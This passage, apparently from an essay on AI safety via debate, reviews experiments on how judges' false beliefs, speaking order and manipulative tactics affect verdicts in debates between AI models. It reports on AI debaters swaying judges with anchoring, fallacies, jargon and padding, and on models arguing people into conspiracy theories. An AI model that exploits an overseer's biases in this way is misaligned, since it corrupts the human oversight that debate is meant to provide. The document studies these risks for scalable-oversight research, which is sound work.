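Neither experiment tested full debate, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. In the first, the two sides wrote their arguments separately and could not reply to each other. In the main experiment, nobody had the job of defending the other answer. In a debate, Bob would know the legal exception that 20 minutes of searching had failed to find, and would have every reason to mention it. The experiments do show that Bob may face a false belief even on an obscure question about which the judge had no opinion. A judge who knows which answer the system normally gives, and has found the system reliable, starts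 out favoring that answer.

### Weak beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tested debate on subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Each of the 507 participants judged only one session, so earlier sessions couldn't influence them. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

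For example, a judge might believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debate would then be about a narrower question, such as American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In that debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued that the government had banned such flights, which limited an existing market. Another copy argued that the government had funded early research and then given up. The judge's false belief makes the second answer, which is also false, sound more likely.

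Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 51.25% to 48.75%. The gain may overstate the effect of debate, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%, and judges who ignored the debate and guessed again would also have improved on average. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, the difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

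Judges who started with less confidence appeared to benefit more, by about 4 percentage points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people's beliefs would be weak, so their results are encouraging for judges who lean towards a falsehood but are weaker evidence about judges who are sure of one.

The experiment also tested whether correcting one mistake affects related ones. Some judges watched a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same subject. Like the judge in Sydney, they could reach the right verdict in the debate and keep the false theory behind their mistake. They answered the question correctly 58.4% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 49% to 67%, so the result doesn't show whether the debates changed their underlying beliefs.

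### Language models as biased judges

Models would do most of the judging in training. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and told it to judge as that person would. These imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

The personas may not have reproduced the people's biases at all, so these results don't establish that a model can be biased like a person and still judge better. In debates, the imitation judges agreed with the corresponding human judges about 66% of the time, only slightly more than the 61% expected from two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% whose mistakes were unrelated. A model that plays a person who distrusts vaccines still has access to whatever it learned about vaccines in training.

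The 78.5% figure is for debates in which the debaters knew the judge's persona, compared with 77.3% when they didn't. Knowing the judge's beliefs therefore didn't help the liar overall, though neither debater had been trained to use that knowledge.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison for 184 claims about climate change, using only model judges. The lone adviser again helped when it was right and did serious harm when it was wrong, while debate gave steadier results. However, GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the honest debater spoke first. About four in five of the climate claims were true, so a judge could score well by judging every claim true.

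Carro and colleagues more directly told models to hold a false belief that implied the wrong answer to the question. Before the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 followed this instruction so closely that only 13% of its answers were right. The share fell to 8% afterwards. A lone adviser raised it from 11% to 21%, but also reduced the accuracy of copies given a true belief from 92% to 75%. As with people, adding an opponent protected true beliefs but made false ones harder to correct.

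Other models reacted differently. With a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. That was the largest improvement, but Gemini still gave the wrong answer about four times out of five. These results are hard to interpret because a judge that never changes its answer might be biased or might only be staying in character. Each model was instructed to answer from its assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave good enough reasons.

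A model may also favor some answers without being told to. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues ran debates on 145 subjective questions, including moral dilemmas. The debaters were four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate and was told to be objective. Different debaters argued each question many times, often swapping sides.

Haiku tended to favour the same answer whoever defended it, doing so in 77.7% of consultancy verdicts and about 85% of debate verdicts. If these figures are the share of verdicts for the more popular answer to each question, a judge choosing at random would score between 58% and 64%, so Haiku was much more consistent than chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that Haiku's prior beliefs probably strongly influenced its decisions.

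That is plausible, but some of the dilemmas were fairly one-sided, and a judge with no opinion would also keep choosing an answer with better arguments. Carro and colleagues didn't ask Haiku for its view before the debates, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. The questions also had no correct answers, so we can't tell how often a prior belief would have led Haiku to a wrong verdict.

Haiku's opinions could also have affected the study's finding that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Since models often share opinions, a debater defending its own view might often have been defending Haiku's too. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it usually rated the ones that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. If those arguments were better but won less often, Haiku may have been favoring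 arguments that matched its opinions. But GPT-5 has opinions too, so its ratings aren't a neutral measure of quality.

### Debaters that had not learned to exploit the judge

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to argue persuasively but didn't train them on the judges' verdicts. Rahman and colleagues found that the debaters most often tried to persuade people by presenting conflicting evidence, which they did in about two-thirds of the debates. The debaters rarely told stories, appealed to emotion or tried to build rapport.

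Training could change that. A debater who argued about masks in front of thousands of judges would learn which facts sceptics dismiss and which anecdotes they like. Kenton and colleagues note that the word limit that kept their trained critic from exploiting the judge may also keep it from fully explaining a subtle error. That would matter most when Bob has to establish a disputed premise. But training might also make Bob better at finding premises the judge accepts, so the correction rates could rise or fall.

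The COVID-19 debates were also about facts that anyone could look up. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters both reliable and misleading web pages. They found reliable pages easily but often needed a special search to find misleading ones. Bob could therefore usually cite a published source for a premise the judge doubted. No such source would exist for a question that only the AI systems can answer, so the judge would have to decide whether to believe Bob.

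## Whether debaters reduce a judge's bias or exploit it

Training would teach debaters to influence the judge's belief bias as well as argue the question. Irving and colleagues expected the best players to do this. They thought it would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

In the seasons debate, Bob could first try to reduce the judge's bias. Before mentioning the date of Earth's closest approach to the Sun, he could ask what January should be like in Australia if distance caused the seasons. The judge would work out that it should be cold before knowing which side this helps, and so would have less reason to resist the conclusion. Alice could then try to amplify the bias. She might remind the judge of the cold Januaries they have lived through and suggest that anyone who says Earth is nearest the Sun in that month is trying to trick them.

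The judge in the earlier calculation is 90% sure of Alice's answer and gives each of Bob's points a weight of 1.2 instead of 3. This example gives Bob four statements and leaves out Alice's own arguments. If Bob uses all four to make points, the judge is still 81% sure that Alice is right. If he uses one to remove the bias and succeeds, his other three points lower the judge's confidence in Alice's answer to 25%, and he wins. But if Alice can restore the bias with a single remark, Bob has wasted a statement and the judge ends up 84% sure that she is right.

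The judge's bias helps whichever debater the judge already agrees with, which isn't always Alice. When the judge starts out right, Bob gains by amplifying the bias and Alice gains by reducing it. If bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, judges will weigh arguments more fairly whether they start out right or wrong. If it is easier to amplify, debate will entrench whatever judges already believe, and training will reward debaters for agreeing with them.

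Irving and colleagues gave no evidence about whether it is easier for debaters to reduce a judge's bias or to exploit it. Later experiments have studied this indirectly, using debates written to exploit judges' biases and conversations in which an AI system argues people into or out of a false belief.

### Debates written to sway the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win votes by exploiting common weaknesses in human judgment. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought that person guilty. Each side made an opening speech, an accusation and a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but couldn't invent any.

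The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways, sometimes for the true side and sometimes for the false one. With one unaltered debate for each story, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built later arguments around facts from the opening speech | 9.2 |
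| Fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal terms that added nothing | 7.2 |
| Length | Used more words and detail than the argument needed | 11.1 |
| All four combined | | 8.6 |

The combined shift was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. No single manipulation had a significant effect, but only about 75 people saw each one, so the experiment was too small to show which of them worked.

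Manipulation also seems to have helped only the second speaker. The side that spoke first won 71% of the votes in the unaltered debates, 67% when it used a manipulation, and 50% when its opponent did. The 8.6-point shift is half the difference between the last two figures. But only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the imbalance may be due to chance.

The published figures imply that judges named the culprit about 51% of the time, no better than chance, with or without a manipulation. Debate may still have helped, because nobody recorded what people would have answered without it, and the innocent suspects were chosen for looking guilty. The manipulations helped the true side about as often as the false one, so they didn't lower accuracy overall.

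After the verdict, judges said whether they had noticed bias and on which side. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who had already voted against a side may have been readier to call it biased, so this gap doesn't show that spotting the manipulation protected them from it. Those who spotted it were also about as accurate as the others (52% against 51%). A judge who marks down a debater for using jargon will mark Bob down too if he uses it. Most judges couldn't reliably tell that anything was wrong, since 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates and 49% reported it in the unaltered ones.

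A more serious limitation of the study as a test of debate is that Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. If they added a fallacy or jargon to Alice's speech, Bob's rebuttal still answered the original version, so he couldn't point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. Those responses are how a debater would be expected to reduce the judge's bias. The experiment shows that judges can be swayed when the opponent doesn't respond to the trick. Also, only one side used tricks at a time, whereas two copies of a trained model would probably both learn them, and the effects might partly cancel.

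The researchers also selected the manipulated debates for their effect. They tested each one on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point figure therefore doesn't estimate how much ordinary jargon or padding affects a judge. The selection crudely resembles training, although training would repeat it many more times.

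Liu and colleagues considered confirmation bias but left it out because it is hard to produce through text alone. Their judges hadn't read the stories, so they had no earlier opinion about who was guilty. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a judge who already believes Alice.

The judges' explanations suggest that an honest debater might help by repeatedly pointing to physical evidence. In the story about a stolen necklace, the culprit's heels had left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a suit with large pockets. Among the judges who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. But relying on physical evidence made little difference in the easiest story, and judges who did so were no less likely to vote for the manipulated side.

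### Speaking first and speaking last

Judges in the same experiment were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. If these figures are taken at face value, speaking order mattered more than any of the manipulations.

However, the true side always spoke first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and always second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 66% and 72% in the first pair of stories, and 51% and 29% in the second. The true side may have benefited from speaking first, or the first two mysteries may have been easier. The difference is significant (*p* < 0.001) if each judge counts as separate evidence, but this comparison really has only four data points, one per story.

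In other experiments, speaking second was an advantage. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model acting as judge tended to side with whoever spoke second. That debater can respond to everything the opponent has said, and nobody can respond to the final statement. Moving second also helped in the handwritten-digit game. When the liar could change their story, the four-pixel judge was about 17 percentage points more accurate if the honest player moved second instead of first. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can ignore the first player's moves and copy any strategy that would win for the first player.

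First impressions can't explain the result with the digits, because the judge saw all the pixels at once. The first account and the last reply may both influence a person who reads the speeches in order, so the direction of the effect could depend on the judge and the format.

Irving and colleagues expected that researchers would be able to measure any such advantage, and suggested three remedies.

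- **Simultaneous statements.** In each round, both debaters write without seeing what the other is writing. Neither has more information, but good play may be harder to learn. As in rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy may involve choosing at random.
- **Two debates.** Alice speaks first in one and Bob in the other, and the judge decides who did better overall. This doubles the judge's reading.
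- **A handicap.** In Go, the player who moves second receives 6.5 extra points. A judge who scores debaters out of 100 could do the same, for example by taking ten points from the first speaker if going first is usually worth ten.

A handicap is harder to apply when the judge only names a winner, but it can still work if the verdicts are noisy enough. If equally good debaters win 60% of the time when they speak first, a debater who wins 65% of the time from that position is probably better than the opponent. If the judge always sides with the first speaker, however, the verdicts contain no information about who argued better, so no handicap can correct for the bias.

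Even when debaters write simultaneously, the judge has to read one statement first, so Carro and colleagues showed the judge each simultaneous debate in both orders and averaged the results. They couldn't do this with turn-based debates, because replies would have appeared before the statements they answered.

These remedies make the positions equal, but a judge's false belief favours Alice in either one. Handicapping whichever answer the judge initially preferred would count against true beliefs as well as false ones.

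### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether evidence can change a false belief. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an unusually large amount. Their 2026 paper, *Just the Facts*, describes two further experiments, with 2,193 Americans, that they ran to find out why.

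Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A language model summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). After a discussion with a model that argued against the theory, they rated it again. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment, which used GPT-4, and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second, which used GPT-5.2. Among people who talked to the model about something else, such as cats and dogs, belief fell by 1.4 points.

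The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 11.9 points when they presented the conversation as a debate, and by 9.1 when they warned people that the model would try to change their minds. A single message instead of a conversation lowered belief by 11.8 points. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, which reduced the drop to 3.8 points. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so it could have missed smaller effects.

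These results are encouraging for Bob. People who firmly believed something false responded to evidence, even when they knew the model was meant to change their minds. Belief in the false claim fell about as much among those who had started out most certain as among the others.

But Bob needs the judge to change sides. Of the people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second. If they had been judges choosing between two answers, Bob would have lost about four times out of five, even if Alice had said nothing. If we treat the average ratings as probabilities, the whole conversation shifted the odds in Bob's favor by a factor of about 2, and he would have needed slightly more than 4. Longer conversations might have convinced more people. The experiments also don't show whether a factor of 2 reflects belief bias, because that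 depends on how strong the model's evidence really was.

A model arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on years of published rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also reduce belief in theories about events that are still developing, when little corrective evidence exists. This matters for debates on questions nobody has yet answered. However, correcting theories about one event didn't make people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting. Belief in other popular theories fell by 3.3 points, a barely significant drop that was no longer significant after adjusting for who returned to the study. Like the judge in Sydney, people may lose one false belief and keep related ones.

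### Arguing people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed with a model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief on the same 100-point scale.

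| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, neither arguing for a theory nor arguing against it was consistently more persuasive, although a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. But arguing against a theory produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. GPT-5.2 was an exception because it mostly refused to promote the theories, and it lowered belief by 14 points when told to argue for them.

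Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made it about two-thirds less successful at promoting conspiracies and had little effect on how well it corrected them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. In comparable conversations where it did as instructed, promoting a theory was only about 3 points less effective than correcting it (*p* = 0.045). A model can still mislead with true statements, as Alice did when she mentioned the warmth of a fire.

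In a debate, nobody can make Alice tell the truth, but Bob can expose her false claims. If the judge believed him every time, Alice would be in about the same position as the model that could use only true claims. She wouldn't refuse to argue, though, since training rewards her for winning. The advantage for the truth would then be closer to 3 points than to the 6 points that separate the two directions in the table. That advantage could be even smaller if the judge's prior belief makes Bob's corrections sound wrong.

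One sequence in the experiments resembled a debate. After a model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Among people who heard only the case against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points, so hearing the false case first appears to have roughly halved the net effect of the true one. The conditions were also unusually favourable to the truth, because the correction came last, the first model couldn't reply to it, and the researchers vouched for it.

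The participants started out unsure, with an average belief of about 55 in the first experiment. In a debate, Alice doesn't need to persuade a judge who already believes her, so she can use all her statements to defend her answer.

### Persuasion with nobody to answer back

Alice may also gain from making more claims than anyone can check. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who prepared in advance and could earn performance bonuses. The debaters moved people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed the position they heard defended, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system,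 compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited AI systems to human-length messages sent at human speed. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (*r* = 0.05).

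In a debate between copies of the same model, neither side is faster. But Alice can make a claim in one sentence that Bob needs a paragraph to refute, so she could still benefit from long statements. Bob's advantage is that he can concentrate on her weakest claim. The people in these conversations had nobody to do that for them. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiments don't show whether AI systems are better at defending truths or falsehoods.

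When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI system had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about political persuasion but would not matter in debate training, where the judge gives a verdict straight away and the debaters learn from it.

For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 problems in physics, probability and similar subjects that have correct answers but that people often get wrong. In an initial test with two options per problem, students answered 47% correctly. In the experiments, participants answered the problems and then discussed some of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The model was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer than for a wrong one, but only with participants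 who had started out very confident. When the model gave only a hint, without discussion, hints toward the correct answer were no more persuasive than hints toward a wrong one.

This may be good news for Bob, who faces a confident judge. Perhaps people examine an argument more carefully when it contradicts something they are sure of, and true arguments hold up better under scrutiny. But people didn't learn from conversation alone which models to trust. Without feedback on the right answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Judges can't get that feedback on questions nobody else can answer, so they would have to rely on the opposing debater to expose false claims.

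Experiments with a single persuader can show how much a judge's belief moves when nobody disagrees. Researchers can't use them to predict a debate's outcome by subtracting Alice's effect from Bob's, because each debater may be able to refute the other's best argument. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the honest side corrected far fewer wrong answers when an opponent defended them. To test the condition Irving and colleagues gave, researchers would need to train both debaters in front of judges with known false beliefs and measure whether those judges give good arguments more or less weight as training goes on.

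## Choosing, combining and training judges

Irving and colleagues list five possible remedies in case people fall below the judge threshold. Researchers could take a majority vote among several judges, give more weight to people who judge well, change the instructions or the setting, find out which questions people judge badly, or teach people to judge better. Any of these might reduce scattered mistakes. A false belief that most people share is harder to correct, because the extra judges and the people who select and train them may hold it too.

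### Majority votes

The argument for voting comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose an odd number of judges, *n*, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability *p*, and one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. As the panel grows, that chance approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below it.

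If each judge on a panel of 11 is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 25%.

| Chance that one judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 33% | 12% | Less than 0.1% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected 45% of wrong answers among all judges and 33% among the most confident. If a misconception is so common that all 11 members of a panel start out wrong, and each independently has a 45% or 33% chance of being corrected, the panel does worse than a single judge.

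Having a panel of judges vote can't change which answer wins more often. If Bob, the honest debater, persuades 45% of judges, he loses most debates before one judge and even more before a panel. If he persuades 55%, he wins more often before a panel than before one judge, so the debaters need fewer debates to learn that honesty wins. When he is losing, they also learn the judges' error faster with a panel.

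The theorem's assumption that judges err independently is also doubtful. People pick up the same mistakes from the same sources, and a misleading argument reaches every judge who reads the transcript. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which involve common misconceptions, for an average of 60%. A panel of 11 is right 92% of the time on the ordinary questions and 8% of the time on the misconceptions, or 71% overall. Larger panels approach 75% but can't exceed it, because they get nearly all of the misconception questions wrong. A researcher who looked only at the averages would see accuracy rise from 60% to 71% and miss the fall from 30% to 8% on the misconceptions.

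Judges with different backgrounds may disagree, which would warn the researchers that something is wrong. For example, people who think summer is hot because Earth is nearer the Sun will say Earth is nearer in July if they live in London and in January if they live in Sydney. But a panel from both cities would agree on the wrong answer if asked why summer is hot. Copies of one model playing different people, like the AI judges with personas in the COVID-19 experiment, may share even more mistakes.

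*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that judges might do better by talking a question through or reviewing each other's work. The judge from Sydney has only one vote, but in a discussion could mention that January is hot there, which might persuade everyone else. Discussion can also spread the majority's mistake, as it did among the groups of language models described earlier. The Delphi technique, used in forecasting, is meant to limit this by having people answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

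### Who resists belief bias

Researchers could also look for people whose beliefs interfere less with their judgment. Such people would be unusual, at least in politics. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of arguments more than the arguments' quality did.

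Irving and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Stanovich and West partly predicted belief bias from cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Their open-mindedness questionnaire asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "A person should always consider new possibilities." *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reports that the scores were moderately associated with skill at evaluating arguments, even after allowing for cognitive ability.

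Torrens and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Differences and the Belief Bias Effect*, found that belief bias was related to how many alternative representations of the premises a person could think of, but not to several measures of reasoning competence. For example, suppose all members of a rowing club can swim, and some people who can swim are vegetarians. Someone might picture a few vegetarian rowers, conclude that some members are vegetarians, and be tempted to stop there because the conclusion is believable. But the vegetarians could all be swimmers who don't belong to the club, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

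*Individual differences in deductive reasoning* (2004) also reports that the ability to generate alternatives was an excellent predictor of performance, while self-report questionnaires were generally poor ones. Testing this ability therefore looks like a better way to choose judges than asking them how open-minded they are. The test is easy to mark because the examiner only has to check whether each imagined situation fits the premises. If failing to imagine alternatives causes the bias, Bob might reduce it by supplying one himself, though a judge may not take his alternative as seriously as their own.

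Deciding which premises to believe is a separate skill, and open-mindedness seems to help less with it. Stanovich and Toplak find it paradoxical that their open-mindedness questionnaire predicts performance on most tests of rational thinking but not who avoids myside bias, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own opinions. More intelligent people also favour their own side about as much as anyone else, unless the task warns them to set their opinions aside.

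The wording of a questionnaire can also exclude people for the wrong reasons. Some statements are about whether people should revise their "beliefs" when they meet contrary evidence. Stanovich and Toplak think a secular person may imagine something minor, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, while a religious person thinks of God. Scores on other researchers' short questionnaires, which had many such statements, correlated with religiosity at roughly −0.5 to −0.7, compared with −0.25 to −0.40 for Stanovich and Toplak's longer versions.

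Even a better questionnaire would change the make-up of a panel. *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, by Stanovich and Toplak, reports preliminary results from about 680 people in which open-mindedness correlated at 0.36 both with the ability to tell true long-standing conspiracy claims from false ones and with liberal political views. Choosing judges this way would probably produce a panel that is harder to fool but more alike politically, and its members may therefore share more mistakes. The same sample provides some evidence against that worry, because liberals were more likely than conservatives to believe that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him, but open-minded people were less likely to believe it.

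### Looking for superjudges

Irving and Askell compare the search for good judges with the Good Judgment Project, in which Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and seemed less prone to cognitive biases. Their skill came partly from methods that improved with practice, and they did even better in teams. Irving and Askell hope researchers can similarly find, train or assemble "superjudges".

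Forecasters are easier to score than debate judges because the event they predict eventually happens or doesn't. For debate judges, Irving and colleagues suggest comparing each person with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, or using independent tests.

Screening judges by how often they agree with the majority can remove the people needed to correct a misconception. Suppose the mixture of questions is the same as before, and the panel is large enough to get every ordinary question right and every misconception wrong. Ann is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question, while Ben is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions but only 10% of the time on misconceptions.

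| Judge | Right answers | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 70% |
| Ben | 70% | 90% |

The researchers would give more weight to Ben. They would make the same mistake if they chose judges by comparing them with experts who share the misconception.

The alternative is to test judges on debates whose answers the researchers know. To learn how a judge handles a false belief, they need debates in which the judge starts out wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges started out wrong in 37% of sessions, and a debate session lasted about 11 minutes. At that rate, collecting 25 such debates from one judge would take about 68 sessions, or more than 12 hours. Even then, the judge's measured correction rate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points due to chance. Researchers could save time by choosing questions that most people get wrong.

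Using only excellent judges might be practical if a model trained on their verdicts decides most debates, since training might then need only a small group of them. But the model would also learn any false belief those judges share and apply it in every debate it decides.

A judge's high score is useful only if the skill carries over to questions without known answers. Irving and Askell consider this necessary for trusting debate. Researchers could test it by choosing people who judge science debates well and giving them debates about law. They can't simply rely on subject experts, since expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Even if average skill carries over, someone who readily gives up mistaken ideas about physics may cling to mistaken ideas about nutrition.

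### Instructions and training

Changing the instructions is easier than finding new judges. Irving and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Kahan for the finding that people can score higher on science tests when the instructions focus on what is known instead of what they believe. For example, someone who rejects evolution may still know what evolutionary theory says about human origins. A debate judge could similarly report which answer the evidence in the transcript supports, whether or not they believe it.

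Asking judges what scientists know should work best when they know the accepted answer but don't believe it. It won't change the verdict in the seasons debate, where the judge thinks scientists also believe that distance from the sun causes the seasons. On a question that only the AI systems can answer, there is no accepted view to report. Telling judges to ignore their beliefs has limits too. In the 1983 experiments, belief bias remained strong even when the instructions stressed logic.

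Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich proposed in 2007 that courtroom judges use checklists to avoid relying too heavily on intuition. A checklist for debates could ask which of Bob's statements the judge rejects, why, and whether the judge has examined Alice's argument as carefully. Bob could also use the answers if he saw them before the debate ended. But people can fill in a checklist with reasons they made up after deciding, so researchers would need to test whether the checklist changes verdicts as well as explanations.

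There is better evidence that training can have lasting effects. According to Irving and Askell, brief training in probability significantly improved people's forecasts even one to two years later. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge reported in 2019 that graduate students who had one training session against confirmation bias made better decisions in a business case that didn't mention bias. Neither study included an opponent trying to mislead the participants.

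Irving and Askell also suggest practice, tournaments and argument mapping. Argument mapping means drawing a diagram of an argument's claims and how they support each other. In the seasons debate, a map might show the judge that their objection to Bob's premise is circular.

Judges probably need feedback when they practise. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned which models to trust only after seeing the correct answers. Judges who practise without answers may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Researchers can provide answers during a course, but only to questions they can already settle. Learning what causes the seasons also won't help a judge with an unrelated misconception.

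Training a judge is also harder than training a forecaster because debaters, unlike world events, adapt to what the trainee has learned. If judges learn to see through Alice's favourite trick, she will lose when she uses it and try something else. Judges would need further training as the debaters improve, and researchers would have to keep testing them against the latest debaters.

### Leaving questions unsettled

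Irving and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge confidently, since developers could then leave those questions out of training or rephrase them. For example, Irving and Askell note that stating probabilities as frequencies, such as "10 out of 1,000 people" instead of "1%", may reduce some biases. If a decision depends on a question that nobody can judge, they think waiting and gathering more information is usually safe. Waiting isn't always possible, as when a driver's brakes fail and the car has to swerve left or right.

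The debaters can point out that a question is too hard. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To refute this, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

*AI safety via debate* gives an example using a board game. Suppose the question is who will win with perfect play, and the debate has room for 100 moves. Alice answers that 100 moves aren't enough to settle the question. They then play the game, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled; otherwise, Alice has justified her admission of ignorance.

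The judge must not accept admissions of ignorance too easily, or the debaters will learn to say that nothing can be known. Developers would notice that problem because the system would stop giving useful answers. They might not notice the opposite problem, in which Alice gives a definite answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob can't convince the judge that she should have.

A false opening claim is likely to win when the judge already believes it confidently. In the seasons debate, Bob might expect the judge to reject his premise about January, so he might argue instead that the judge needs to look up some facts before deciding. But a judge who is 90% sure why summer is hot sees little need to look anything up. Alice can say that the answer is obvious, and the judge will agree.

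Developers can't rely on the judge's confidence to find cases where the judge already believes the false claim. In the COVID-19 experiment, excluding every session where the judge started with low or moderate confidence would have discarded almost half the data and barely improved accuracy. Confidence after the debate might work better, because the debates made it a more accurate guide to whether the judge was right. Filtering by it would still miss a judge whom the debate made more confident in the same mistake.

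Disagreement within a panel is no better as a warning. If each of 11 judges independently has a 90% chance of being right, at least nine will agree on the right answer 91% of the time. If a misconception cuts each judge's chance to 10%, at least nine will agree on the wrong answer just as often. The votes split the same way in both cases, so the developers can't tell from the split whether a misconception has misled the judges.

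Developers could look for subjects in which people do badly on questions with known answers. If judges often get physics problems wrong when intuition is misleading, developers could stop relying on their verdicts about similar problems. But this would miss an isolated mistake in a subject that people otherwise judge well, such as the belief that 91 is prime.

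## Debate rules for judges who are wrong in unknown places

Developers could keep the same judge and change the debate rules so that the verdict comes out right even if the judge is wrong about a few questions that nobody has identified. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 paper, proposed such a rule in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written for AISI in 2025. The rule gives Bob a limited power to overrule the judge.

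### The judge as an oracle

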